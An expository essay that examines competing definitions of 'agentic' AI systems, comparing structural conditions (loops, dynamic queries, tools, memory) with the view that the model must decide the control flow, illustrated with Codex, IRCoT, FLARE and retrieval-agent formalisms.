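# Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Calling an AI System Agentic

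## Conditions, definitions and how a language-model agent works

In artificial intelligence, an agent is roughly a system that pursues a task by acting on its surroundings and adjusting to the results. Developers now apply the adjective "agentic" mostly to systems built around a large language model, a program trained on text to produce more text. A program that reads a software project's files, edits them, runs the tests and edits again is a standard example of an agentic system, while a chatbot that answers one question from its training alone is a standard example of a non-agentic one. Many systems lie between the two, and the word has no settled definition. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) reports that some authors call any component that takes a prompt and returns a response an agent, while others require tools, an ability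 to plan, or some control over the order of steps.

One way to decide whether a system is agentic is to look at its structural features, meaning how it is built and connected. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in the survey *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), list four: iterative control, dynamic queries, tool mediation and state persistence. They call all four necessary for the label but say that the four are not sufficient to guarantee stability or safety, which is a claim about a system's behaviour rather than about what to call it.

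Whether a system is called agentic affects how it is evaluated and which rules apply to it. Evaluators give question-answering models fixed sets of questions, such as MMLU, and give agents multi-step tasks in working software, such as the code repairs in SWE-bench. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) separates these two kinds of benchmark because a model can do well on the questions and still be unreliable at finishing a long task. A procurement rule or compulsory safety test for "agentic" systems also needs a definition of the term, and a product that falls just outside that definition is not covered, whatever it can do.

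### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A necessary condition is a feature that a thing must have to belong to a class or have a property. A sufficient condition is a feature, or a set of features, that guarantees that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003) uses the example of a mother. Being female and being a parent are each necessary for being a mother, and together they are sufficient. Neither is sufficient alone, since a father is a parent and a childless woman is female.

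The father and the childless woman are counterexamples, and one counterexample is enough to refute a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* sets out the standard treatment, in which a statement of the form "if p, then q" is false only when p holds and q does not. "If someone is a parent, she is a mother" claims that parenthood is sufficient for motherhood, and one father refutes it. A claim of necessity puts the necessary condition in the place of q. "If someone is a mother, she is married" claims that marriage is necessary for motherhood, and one unmarried mother refutes it.

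To refute a claim that certain features are sufficient for a property, a critic needs something that has the features but lacks the property. To refute a claim that a feature is necessary, the critic needs something that has the property but lacks the feature. For example, a backup script that retries a failed copy until it succeeds runs in a loop, but hardly anyone would call it agentic. The script counts against the claim that a loop is sufficient for the label, but not against the claim that a loop is necessary. Refuting the second claim would require an agentic system with no loop.

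A condition is also always necessary or sufficient *for* something. Being a female parent is sufficient for being a mother and plainly not sufficient for being a patient one. In the same way, a list of features could be sufficient for calling a system agentic and tell us nothing about whether the system is safe to run. Mishra and colleagues give the reason in their own case: a system may have the right loops and still fail because of "an unaligned policy or corrupted memory". (A policy, in this literature, is the rule that maps what the system has in memory to its next action. In the systems discussed here it is mostly a language model.)

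The survey by Mishra and colleagues leaves another gap. At the end of the background section, they promise a definition in terms of "necessary and sufficient conditions", but the heading of the list that follows mentions only necessary properties. They deny that the four listed features are sufficient for safety, but do not say whether they are sufficient for calling a system agentic.

### Stipulative and descriptive definitions

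How much a counterexample counts against a definition depends on the kind of definition. A stipulative definition assigns a meaning to a term, whether or not anyone has used the term that way before. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) introduces the word "raimex" for a rational, imaginative, experiencing being. Raimexes are then rational, necessarily and with certainty, so a critic cannot find an irrational one and can object only that the word is useless.

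A descriptive definition, by contrast, has to fit existing usage, and can be criticized if it doesn't. The weaker standard of fit requires that no actual thing be a counterexample, and a stricter one extends this to every possible thing. This difference matters a lot for "agentic", because only the stricter standard lets critics use hypothetical systems as counterexamples.

Weber's survey contains both a stipulative and a descriptive definition. Weber stipulates a deliberately minimal meaning for "AI agent", a component that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools, and acknowledges that other authors require more. For the descriptive definition, of "copilot", Weber examined commercial products and research prototypes sold or published under that label and concluded that it denotes a design in which a central router passes each request to a specialised worker, which operates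 a host application while the user confirms the steps. One entry in Weber's table, the ADMA Copilot, has neither the router design nor the user's control. It is a counterexample if the definition is meant to cover every copilot, but a tolerable exception if the definition is only meant to describe what vendors usually mean. A similar mismatch would not count against the stipulated meaning of "agent".

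Many technical definitions mix the two kinds. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used "explication" for a definition that keeps the central uses of a term and stipulates the rest, usually for some purpose. The definition in *SoK* is probably best read as an explication. Mishra and colleagues want to clear up an ambiguity in the literature, so they have to stay close to usage, but they also draw a line where usage is unclear. Someone who disagrees can object that the definition leaves out a central use of the word or that it serves its purpose badly. Either objection is stronger than pointing to an odd borderline case.

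This also explains what Mishra and colleagues mean by calling their four features "analytically necessary". Philosophers call a sentence analytic when it is true by virtue of what its words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Pediatricians are doctors". "Pediatricians are rich" is not analytic, because its truth depends on what pediatricians earn. W. V. O. Quine and his followers doubted that anyone could draw this line in general, but the doubt has less force for a term whose meaning an author has just laid down. An analytically necessary feature is necessary by definition. A system that keeps no state from step to step falls outside the class because of what Mishra and colleagues mean by the class name, and no experiment could show otherwise. By contrast, finding out whether systems with these four features are stable requires studying how they behave.

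### One run of an agent

A language model produces text. It cannot open a file or search the web itself, so other software acts on that text. Guo and colleagues therefore represent a language-model agent as a pair, ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is the "harness", the software that supplies the model's input, carries out the actions its output specifies and stores results. They describe the model as necessary for the agent but not sufficient, because a model alone does not determine which actions are allowed or where the long-term state is kept.

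*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes one such harness in detail. Codex is OpenAI's software agent, and the version described runs on the user's own computer. Suppose the user asks it to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. Codex first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of available tools (a shell for running commands, a planning tool and web search), a note on which folders the shell may write to, the current directory and, at the end, the user's request. It then sends the prompt to the model.

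The reply contains either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that outside software carries out. In Bolin's example, the first reply is a tool call to print the README in the shell. Codex runs the command, adds the call and the file's contents to the prompt, and sends the prompt back to the model. The model might then return an edit, a request for another file, or a message. This cycle of choosing an action, observing the result and choosing again is the control loop. It repeats until the model returns a message with no further tool call, which in this example reports that the diagram is in place. Control then passes back to the user.

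Codex resends the history with every call instead of relying on the server to keep it, and each new prompt normally begins with the whole previous one. The growing prompt therefore serves as the agent's working memory, the information it carries from step to step within a task. The model's context window limits how much text one call can involve, and a single turn may include hundreds of tool calls, so Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version when it passes a set length. Long-term memory, which a system stores and reuses across separate tasks, is another component, but the README job does not need it.

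Codex ends the turn when the model stops requesting tools. This stopping rule depends on the model's output, so the turn would end the same way even if the diagram were wrong.

The pattern is older than Codex. *ReAct* (2022), whose name combines "reasoning" and "acting", gave an early statement of it for language models. It adds the space of language, L, to the agent's set of possible actions, A, to get a larger set, Â = A ∪ L. A written thought then counts as an action, like a search or a click, but it changes nothing outside the system and only adds to the text from which the model produces its next step. A trajectory is the full record of a run, with its memory states, actions and observations in order.

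### From a single search to model-directed search

Mishra and colleagues developed their conditions for systems that look things up in documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a language model answers using documents fetched from a collection. In the original design, from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), a retriever uses the input x to find documents z, and a generator produces the answer y from x and z. In the form common today, software splits the collection into passages beforehand and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. When a question arrives, the software turns it into a vector too, finds the nearest passages and adds them to the prompt. The language model has no part in the search and only writes an answer from the prompt it receives.

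A single search works when the question resembles the text that answers it. Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues (2022), in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, give an example where it does not: "In what country was Lost Gravity manufactured?" Lost Gravity is a roller coaster, and the Wikipedia page that the question retrieves does not mention where it was made. To answer the question, a system has to learn that a company called Mack Rides built the roller coaster and then look up Mack Rides, which the question does not mention.

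IRCoT repeats the search by a fixed rule. It first fetches paragraphs using the question as the query. The model then writes one sentence of reasoning, which becomes the next query. A sentence naming Mack Rides, for instance, brings in paragraphs about the company. Writing and fetching alternate until the model writes "answer is" or reaches eight steps, and a separate stage then answers the question from everything collected. With GPT-3 as the model, IRCoT raised the share of relevant paragraphs found by 11.3 to 22.6 percentage points over a single search, across four sets of multi-step questions. On one set, retrieval improved by 21 points but the answers did not improve, probably because GPT-3 had already learned much of the material.

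IRCoT uses the model's words as search queries, but the designer has fixed nearly everything else. The system searches the same collection after every sentence of reasoning until the end, whether or not a search is needed. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore classes IRCoT as iterative and groups it with designs whose control flow, the order in which the steps run, is fixed in advance. It reserves "agentic" for systems in which the model decides at run time whether to search, what to search for, which source to use and when to stop. "Decides" here means that the model's output, rather than a schedule written beforehand, determines the next step, and it need not imply anything about a mind.

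Systems gradually gave the model more control over retrieval. Self-RAG, an early example, trained a model to emit special markers that indicate whether it needs outside evidence and how good the retrieved passages are. Search-o1 lets a model search on demand while it reasons, and Search-R1 uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to teach a model to mix reasoning with searching. To answer the roller-coaster question, such a system could look up Mack Rides, rephrase the query or try another source if the result didn't help, and stop once it had the country. It could also waste searches or stop too early. Tang and colleagues warn that giving the model more control is not always better, and that a fixed workflow, with its steps set before the system runs, may be cheaper and more reliable for simple questions.

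## The structural view and its four conditions

On the structural view, a system is agentic if it has a loop, queries composed at run time, tools, and memory that carries over between steps. The view is practical because an inspector can look for these parts before anyone runs the system, without working out what, if anything, the system is trying to achieve. For example, two reviewers can agree that a coding assistant has a shell even if they disagree about whether it has goals.

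### What inspection can establish

Much of an agent exists as text before it runs. *Agents as Software* (2026) lists parts that can be examined without running the program, a method called static analysis. These include prompts, tool descriptions, memory settings and workflow structure. Wang, Hou and colleagues analyzed 5,399 real programs this way in *AgentFlow* (2026). Their tool reads source code written with any of five agent frameworks and draws a graph of the agents, prompts, models, tools, memory stores and approval rules, with links showing which of these can call or supply input to others.

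One example in the paper uses about 25 lines of code to define a research agent that can search the web and hand the job to a second agent, which can send email if a person approves. The two agents share a stored session. An inspector can find the tools and the memory by reading the code, and can see that the search function takes a text query for the model to fill in. The framework provides the loop.

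Inspection can also reveal faults. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched 6,549 repositories for agent loops with no effective limit. Their tool flagged 74 loops, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. In one project, the program keeps calling the model as long as its replies contain web search requests, and adds each exchange to the message history. The code doesn't limit the number of rounds.

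Watching the system perform instead can mislead. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid, 2026) reports that a panel at a global bank scored ten platforms on nine capabilities after live vendor demonstrations. The nine scores rose and fell together almost perfectly (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely separate items agree, was 0.98), with no obvious reason why a platform good at managing memory should also support many communication protocols. Ali and colleagues suspect a halo effect, in which an impressive demonstration raised every score. They recommend asking vendors for separate evidence of each capability.

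Inspection also has limits. In the email example, an inspector cannot tell from the code whether the research agent will search, hand over the job or trigger an email, because that depends on the model's output at run time. The graph that Wang and colleagues draw therefore includes every path the program permits. An inspector can learn from it what a system could do next, and the structural view has to base the label on that. Wang and colleagues also leave out finished products such as Claude Code and agents made in low-code builders, so a regulator who wanted to check those would need another method.

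### The formal model

Mishra and colleagues put their conditions in a mathematical setting. They model agentic retrieval as a finite-horizon partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A Markov decision process describes a task in which a decision-maker acts repeatedly and each action can change the situation. The next situation depends only on the present one and the action. "Partially observable" means that the decision-maker gets evidence about the situation but does not see it directly, and "finite-horizon" means that the number of steps has a limit. The model has these parts:

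- The hidden state, s, is the true situation. In a search task it includes what the documents contain, which the system cannot know until it looks.
- The actions, which make up the set A, are to retrieve, to reason, to use a tool and to stop. The action at step t is aₜ.
- The observations are what comes back, such as a passage or an error message. The observation that follows aₜ is oₜ₊₁. An observation function, O, gives the probability of each possible observation.
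- The policy, π, picks the next action from what is in memory. Mishra and colleagues make it stochastic, so it gives each action a probability.
- The memory, Mₜ, is what the system carries at step t. (M stood for the model in the pair ⟨M, H⟩ earlier, but it stands for memory here.)
- The step limit, T_max, is the largest number of steps that a run may take.

An ideal decision-maker in a POMDP would keep a belief state, bₜ, which assigns a probability to every possible hidden state and changes after each observation. No language-model agent can do this for everything a document collection might contain. Mishra and colleagues therefore approximate the belief state with memory, which is ordinary text, and write bₜ ≈ Mₜ.

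The textbook version of this model, as in *How To Train Your World Model* (2026), has seven parts: states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards, observations, observation probabilities, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. All seven describe the task, and the policy is not included because it is what one looks for once the task is fixed. Mishra and colleagues instead include the policy and the memory and leave the reward for later, which makes sense if the aim is to define a kind of system rather than a kind of problem.

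Other work on the same kind of software omits the hidden state. In *GRASP*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent using an ordinary Markov decision process whose state is the question, the history so far and the number of turns left. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also treats the current context as the state. The choice matters little, since one program can fit either description.

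A POMDP can describe a system that is plainly not agentic. For example, a program that searches once and then answers is a POMDP with a very short horizon and a policy that always does the same thing. Fitting the formal model therefore does not make a system agentic, so the four conditions are needed to distinguish agentic systems from other systems.

### The conditions and their formal parts

Iterative control means that the system runs in a loop, with the policy π selecting each action. Dynamic queries are queries the system writes while it runs, and they belong to the action set A because sending a query is an action. Tool mediation means that the system interacts with the world through external software. Mishra and colleagues match it to the observation function O because the system observes a tool's output. State persistence means that the system keeps information from one step to the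 next, which corresponds to the memory Mₜ.

The prompt for the agentic system in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) shows how these conditions look in practice. It supplies the user's query and the results of previous tool calls, which together serve as memory. It offers two actions, answering and retrieving documents, and invites the model to rewrite the query and retrieve again if the documents could be better. It also gives the current reasoning step and the maximum number of steps.

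The conditions overlap somewhat. A query has to go to some search tool, so a retrieval system with dynamic queries nearly always has tool mediation as well. But a program that sends the same request to a weather service every hour uses a tool without composing anything. Mishra and colleagues describe iterative control as "non-deterministic action selection", which, read literally, would exclude a language model set to pick its most probable output every time. They presumably don't intend this, and a deterministic policy is just a stochastic one that gives a single action a probability of 1.

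### A two-hop question, step by step

The roller-coaster question is a two-hop question because the system needs one fact before it can look up the other. Another example, from a standard set of such questions, is "Why did the founder of Versus die?" Versus is a fashion label founded by Gianni Versace. The table shows a made-up run, with the passages and the memory shortened.

| Step | Action | Observation | Memory after the step |
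|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | M₀: the question |
| 0 | a₀: retrieve "founder of Versus" | o₁: a passage naming Gianni Versace as the founder | M₁: the question; Gianni Versace founded Versus |
| 1 | a₁: reason that the cause of his death is still missing | o₂: nothing new from outside | M₂: the question; Gianni Versace founded Versus; cause of death missing |
| 2 | a₂: retrieve "Gianni Versace cause of death" | o₃: a passage about his shooting in Miami Beach in 1997 | M₃: the question; Gianni Versace founded Versus; cause of death missing; someone shot him in 1997 |
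| 3 | a₃: reason that the passages now answer the question | o₄: nothing new from outside | M₄: everything in M₃; enough evidence to answer |
| 4 | a₄: stop, with the answer that he was shot | | |

The second search depends on a name that appears in M₁ but not in M₀. A system without state persistence would have lost the name by step 2. One without dynamic queries could only send the original question again, and one without a loop would have had to answer from the first passage. Without a search tool, the system would have had no passages.

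This explains why the four features belong together in a system that looks things up. It doesn't show that a system needs them to be called "agentic", which depends on how the word is defined. A model that learned about Versace's death in training could also answer the question without searching.

### Answer quality against cost

Mishra and colleagues also state what a good policy should achieve. They write a run as a trajectory, τ = (M₀, a₀, o₁, M₁, …, M_T), and ask for the policy π that maximises

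E[ R(y, y*) − λ · Σ C(aₜ) ].

Here y is the system's answer, y* is an ideal answer, and R scores how well y matches y*. C(aₜ) is the cost of one action in time, tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) and use of paid services, and Σ adds up these costs over the run. The number λ (lambda) sets how much answer quality the operator will give up to save one unit of cost. E is the average over runs, needed because the same policy can produce different runs.

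Suppose, with invented numbers, that a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, that each retrieval or reasoning step subtracts λ from the score, and that stopping subtracts nothing. A system that fetches once takes 1 step and is right 50% of the time. A loop takes 4 steps, as in the table, and is right 90% of the time. With λ at 0.05, the single fetch scores 0.50 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.45 and the loop scores 0.90 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.70, so the loop is better. With λ at 0.2, the single fetch scores 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 and the loop scores 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, so the single fetch is better. The two scores are equal when 0.50 − λ = 0.90 − 4λ, which gives a λ of about 0.13.

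The best policy in this framework may therefore loop very little, or not search at all if the penalty per step is high enough. A system that guessed without searching and was right 35% of the time would score 0.35 whatever the value of λ, which beats both of the others when λ is 0.2. In training, Gandhi and colleagues also reward their agent for using fewer turns, but only when its answer scores above 0.5, so that it gains nothing from a quick wrong guess.

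The objective plays no part in the definition, so a system that searches in circles and answers badly meets the four conditions as fully as one with an excellent policy. Mishra and colleagues' formula also has no term for harm. Unless someone built harm into R or C, even the policy that scored best on answer quality and cost could leak a user's private files through its search queries.

### The contrast with FLARE

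Mishra and colleagues mark the boundary of the class with FLARE, a system they place outside it. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced FLARE in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*. It searches when the model's confidence is low. The model first drafts the next sentence of its answer without searching, assigning a probability to each token. If every token's probability reaches a set threshold, FLARE keeps the sentence. If any falls below it, FLARE builds a query from the draft, fetches documents and has the model write the sentence again using them. This repeats for each sentence until the answer is complete. With the threshold at 0 FLARE never searches, and at 1 it searches for every sentence.

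Suppose the model drafts "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania" but assigns a low probability to the university's name. Biden attended the University of Delaware, so a search for the whole sentence could return pages about the wrong university. FLARE either removes the low-probability words before searching or has a second model turn them into a question about which university he attended.

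With GPT-3.5 as the model, FLARE answered 51.0% of a set of two-hop questions exactly right, compared with 39.4% for a single search and 28.2% for no search. A more recent test in *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) was less favourable. It compared FLARE, run with a small model, with an agent that kept searching up to a limit. FLARE used 72% to 79% fewer rounds of search, but its accuracy was 6.3 and 3.2 percentage points lower on two of the three question sets and about the same on the third.

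Mishra and colleagues call FLARE "Active RAG" and describe it as "fundamentally a single-pass generative process". They compare it with an agentic system, which plans separately from writing the answer, calls tools explicitly, prunes its memory, and can discard a poor result and try a new query. In their comparison, a probability threshold triggers FLARE's searches, the fetched text only accumulates, and the system cannot correct what it has already written.

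Some of this does not fit FLARE, the system that Jiang and colleagues built. FLARE repeats its cycle for every sentence, and Tang and colleagues classify it as iterative. It discards earlier documents at each new search to stay within the model's input limit, so the fetched text does not accumulate. It also replaces doubtful sentences, which is a kind of correction, though it cannot return to a sentence it has accepted. Jiang and colleagues also tested a variant in which the model writes search requests into its text as it generates it. This variant did worse, at 42.4%, but its requests are hard to distinguish from explicit tool calls.

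On a plain reading, FLARE meets all four conditions. It loops, composes queries at run time, uses a search tool and carries its partial answer from step to step. If Mishra and colleagues are right to leave it out, two explanations are possible. The four conditions may not be sufficient, and FLARE may fail a further one, such as having a separate planning stage. Or "iterative control" may require the policy to select each action as well as loop, and applying a threshold may not count as selecting. Mishra and colleagues do not settle the matter, because they list only necessary conditions.

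The second explanation is more interesting, but it rests on a fine distinction. Codex, the coding agent described earlier, continues its loop when the model's reply contains a tool call. FLARE queries the search engine when the model's draft contains a low-probability token. In both cases, ordinary code applies a fixed rule to the model's output. But a tool call specifies what to do next, whereas FLARE's designers chose to treat a low probability, a by-product of writing a sentence, as a signal to search. This difference seems real, but it concerns what determines the next step, so someone who checked only for loops, tools and memory would miss it.

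### Tensions within the definition

Mishra and colleagues list four properties, but their table matching properties to formal parts includes a fifth, termination, which they match to the step limit T_max. A step limit is better understood as something a usable agent should have than as a condition for being agentic. Hardly anyone uses "agentic" in a way that requires one. If a limit were necessary, the runaway programs that Hou and colleagues found would not be agentic, and a coding agent would stop being agentic once someone removed its limit.

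A step limit is useful when an agent doesn't reliably stop by itself. Roh and Han gave a search agent a budget of eight rounds. With a three-billion-parameter model, the agent used up the budget on 78% to 88% of questions, while with a seven-billion-parameter model it stopped by itself almost every time. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), a run can end because the policy finishes, because it reaches a limit or because a safeguard catches repeated queries. The stop action and the step limit are separate ways to end a run, and a system can have one without the other. For example, *AB-RAG* (2026) points out that FLARE has no explicit retrieval budget. Mishra and colleagues use a finite-horizon model, which has a step limit by definition, but they don't include termination in their list of necessary properties.

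The rule for updating memory also contains a slip. After an action, the new memory should contain the old memory and the latest observation, but Mishra and colleagues add the observation function O instead of the observation itself. In the standard model, which *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) sets out, O gives the probability of receiving an observation given the state and the action. After the first search about Versus, memory should hold the passage about Gianni Versace, not a function that gives the probability of each possible passage. The system couldn't evaluate that function anyway, because it depends on the hidden state.

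The mistake is easily fixed by using Ali and colleagues' update, mₜ₊₁ = μ(mₜ, oₜ, aₜ), where μ is any procedure that turns the old memory, the observation and the action into a new memory. This form also allows deleting material, which Mishra and colleagues count as a mark of agentic systems. The mistake affects nothing else, since their trajectory τ correctly records observations.

The word "persistence" is harder to interpret, because it could mean persistence from step to step or from one session to another. The formal model supports the narrower meaning, since Mₜ changes with the steps of a single run. Later in the survey, Mishra and colleagues write that agentic RAG must manage "memory that persists across episodes", and they describe systems that store information between sessions. But they also list ReAct as a representative agentic system and describe its memory as a "short-term scratchpad",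 which lasts only as long as the task. If long-term memory were necessary, ReAct would not qualify, and neither would a coding agent that starts each job afresh. State persistence therefore has to mean working memory within one run.

The taxonomy is the hardest part to reconcile with the four conditions. Mishra and colleagues sort agentic systems by retrieval strategy, and one class is one-shot retrieval, where the system searches once and then answers from a fixed set of documents. They write that this "remains a class" within agentic RAG whether or not the system has a planner. Such a system doesn't use what it finds to search again, so it seems to fail the conditions of iterative control and dynamic queries. Their table of archetypes gives the original 2020 RAG design as an example, although they say elsewhere that classical RAG need not be agentic if its retrieval is specified in advance.

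One possible defence is that the conditions describe what a system can do, not what it does on every run. An agent that could have searched again but found the answer at once is still agentic on that run. This reading suits a view based on inspection, and it also fits the objective, since a good policy will often stop early when steps are heavily penalised. But it does not justify classing one-shot retrieval as agentic, because the original RAG design cannot search again. The simplest repair is to treat one-shot retrieval as a baseline and remove it from the agentic classes. IRCoT, which searches on a fixed schedule, is harder to place. Mishra and colleagues include it among their agentic archetypes, yet they say in their conclusion that they have distinguished agentic behaviour from iterative retrieval.

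## The control view, on which the model must decide the next step

Tang and colleagues avoid this conflict by sorting retrieval systems by who decides the control flow. They describe five classes. A linear system runs each stage once, and a branching system runs several paths in parallel and merges the results. An iterative system alternates between searching and writing, and a recursive system splits a question into parts and handles each part the same way. In these four classes, the designer fixes the control flow in advance, including any loops. In the fifth class, agentic systems, the model chooses the path while the system runs.

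On this view, a system is agentic only if the model decides the next step. Having loops, tools and memory is not enough. Tang and colleagues argue that searching repeatedly or splitting up questions doesn't make a system agentic, because a fixed pipeline can do both. Any loop needs a rule for whether to continue, but in an agentic system the model also decides what to do next.

### IRCoT as a test case

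The designer of a system that loops can still decide much of what it does. IRCoT, for example, uses each sentence of the model's reasoning as the next search query. If the model writes several sentences at once, the code keeps the first and discards the rest. Each search adds a set number of paragraphs to a collection of at most 15. In the version that Trivedi, Khot and colleagues ran with GPT-3, the answering stage doesn't use the model's earlier reasoning, and the model reasons again from the collected paragraphs.

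Suppose the system is looking for the country where Lost Gravity was made, and the paragraphs about Mack Rides don't include it. An agentic system could switch to a web search or open a page mentioned in an earlier passage. In IRCoT, the model can only write another sentence, and the code can only use that sentence to search the same collection.

IRCoT is a less clear case than it looks, though, because its model already makes two of the four choices that Tang and colleagues assign to the model in an agentic system. It words each query, and it ends the loop when it writes "answer is". They add that the real difference is whether the model can adjust the search path based on what it has found. IRCoT passes a literal reading of this test, since a sentence naming Mack Rides takes the search somewhere the original question would not. Tang and colleagues' classification makes sense only if "path"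 means the order and kind of steps, not the subject of the searches. In that sense, IRCoT's path is always search, write, search, write, and only its length varies.

IRCoT appears to meet the four structural conditions, since it has a loop, queries composed at run time, a search tool and a growing store of paragraphs. On the control view it is still not agentic, so it would be a counterexample to the claim that the four conditions are sufficient. Mishra and colleagues consider IRCoT agentic, and anyone who agrees with them will treat it as a counterexample to the control view instead.

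### Workflows and agents

The control view was common among software developers before Tang and colleagues applied it to retrieval. *Building effective agents*, a guide Anthropic published in December 2024, distinguishes workflows, in which models and tools follow "predefined code paths", from agents, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. One of the guide's workflows is a loop in which, for example, one model call drafts a literary translation and another criticises it, repeatedly, so looping alone does not make a system an agent.

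However, the guide calls both kinds "agentic systems". By its definitions, IRCoT is agentic but not an agent, whereas Tang and colleagues use "agentic" only for systems that the guide would call agents. Part of the dispute over the word is therefore only about whether it should cover both kinds or just agents.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice*, a more recent page, similarly defines an agent as a model that directs its own processes and tool use "rather than following a fixed script", and adds that the agent works in a loop. In its example, a user asks Claude to submit receipts from a business trip, and the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding a nightly cap. Claude might then ask whether to fetch the company's expense policy before trying again. A fixed script could do this only if its designer had foreseen the problem.

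*What is an agent?* (2024), by LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, defines an agent as a system that uses a language model to decide the control flow of an application. The company still uses this definition. Ou (2026), in *What is an AI agent?*, explains that a system becomes an agent when the model chooses the next step, instead of only producing text while code runs a set sequence.

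Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, compares the Anthropic and LangChain definitions as evidence that the term is imprecise. The two definitions are similar, but they differ on routers. Suppose a model reads each message to a help desk and sends it to either a refund procedure or a technical one, and ordinary code does the rest. The model has decided the control flow once, so the system fits LangChain's definition, although the 2024 post admits that most people would expect more of an agent. Anthropic's guide classifies routing as a workflow rather than an agent.

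### Policy execution and policy generation

In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, the computer scientist Foster (2026) develops the control view into a general theory. He begins by describing agentic systems as ones that persist, act without being prompted, pursue goals and work in open environments, but concedes that many older systems have some or all of these properties.

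One of Foster's examples is the Kubernetes operator. Kubernetes is software that keeps programs running across a group of computers, and an operator is a program that manages part of such a system. If three copies of a website are supposed to be running and one crashes, the operator detects this and starts another. It runs indefinitely, acts unprompted and works towards a target state, but a developer wrote the rule linking each observation to a correction in advance. Foster calls this policy execution, and he applies the term to automated trading systems and to spacecraft that follow mission plans with prepared contingencies.

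He argues that present-day agents do something different, which he calls policy generation. Given a goal in ordinary language, an agent works out a course of action that did not exist before someone stated the goal. For instance, an agent asked to find out why a website is slow might read the logs, identify the database as a possible cause, write a test and change a setting, although nobody had listed those steps.

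Foster's working definition describes an agent as a tuple, (G, Π, M, E):

- G is the goal specification, which may be incomplete and may change.
- Π is the policy generator. It determines courses of action at run time from goals, observations, memory and the available capabilities. Its output can be a whole plan or a single action.
- M is memory that persists across interactions and affects later behaviour.
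- E is the environment interface, meaning the actions the agent can take and the observations it can receive. (E stood for an average earlier.)

Authority is not in the tuple, because Foster treats it as part of the relationship between an agent and whoever it acts for. The definition excludes a language model without memory, a robot on a preset trajectory and the Kubernetes operator, which has a policy but no policy generator. It may exclude too much, because Foster distinguishes M from temporary working state. On a strict reading, a coding agent that starts each job afresh would not be an agent.

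The operator is a weaker counterexample to the four structural conditions than IRCoT is. It has a loop, acts through other software and keeps track of state, but its requests follow templates, so it arguably has no dynamic queries. It is a better counterexample to a definition that requires only persistence, initiative and a goal.

### The planning objection

Foster distinguishes policy generation from automated planning, which has produced new courses of action for decades. He mentions Remote Agent, which made plans for a spacecraft about 25 years ago. Foster says a planner needs engineers to first write a model of the task, specifying how to represent the situation, what each action does to it and what counts as reaching the goal. The planner then has the difficult task of searching the possibilities that the model allows.

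A language-model agent usually has no such model, or only an incomplete one. While it acts, it has to work out which observations matter, what a tool will do and whether an action can be undone. A coding agent that finds an unfamiliar script may have to read or run it to learn what it does. Foster's condition is that the agent does not *need* a complete model from its designers, so giving an agent full documentation would not make it a mere planner.

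This answer separates the two kinds of system fairly well, but Foster does not treat the boundary as sharp. He describes a continuum from a fixed procedure to a parameterised policy, then a planner or synthesiser, and finally open-ended policy generation. A script that always runs the same commands would come first, followed by a controller that adjusts the numbers in a fixed formula, then Remote Agent, then a general coding agent. Each stage moves more of what determines behaviour from design time to run time, and Foster uses "agency" for the far end.

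The distinction matters for testing because testers can examine a policy directly if it exists before deployment, but can examine only the generator if the system produces its policy at run time. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) relies on the same distinction. A developer who wires up a workflow fixes a graph of steps, which an analysis tool can extract from the source code. A main agent that coordinates the same work through free-form prompts may loop, skip a required step or act before checking a precondition.

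### What "decides" can mean

A trained model's parameters normally stay the same throughout a task, so it is a fixed function that gives the same output probabilities for the same input. In the formal model of Mishra and colleagues, the language model is the policy π, a rule that maps memory to action. The Kubernetes operator also has a rule that maps what it observes to what it does. Random sampling from the model's output doesn't distinguish the model from the operator, since adding randomness to the operator would not make it an agent.

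Foster accepts that a model is a fixed function when it runs, and that surprising behaviour does not distinguish agents, since systems trained by reward can surprise their designers too. The important point for him is that nobody had to list the relevant behaviours or model the task beforehand. The operator and the agent therefore differ in where the details of the next step come from. A developer wrote the operator's response for that kind of situation, while the agent's response comes from a general-purpose function that nobody wrote with the situation in mind. This difference is real, but it concerns the function's origin and generality and has no bearing on whether the model is free to do otherwise.

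A second reading of "decides" is easier to check. On this reading, the model decides the next step if changing only its reply, with the code and situation kept the same, can lead to a different kind of step. With Codex, a different reply can lead to reading a file, editing one, running a test or ending the turn. With IRCoT, it leads to a search with different words or to the end of the loop. If a program gets a summary from a model and then emails it, the next step is the same for every reply. This reading treats the model as one component among others, so it doesn't matter that the model is a fixed function.

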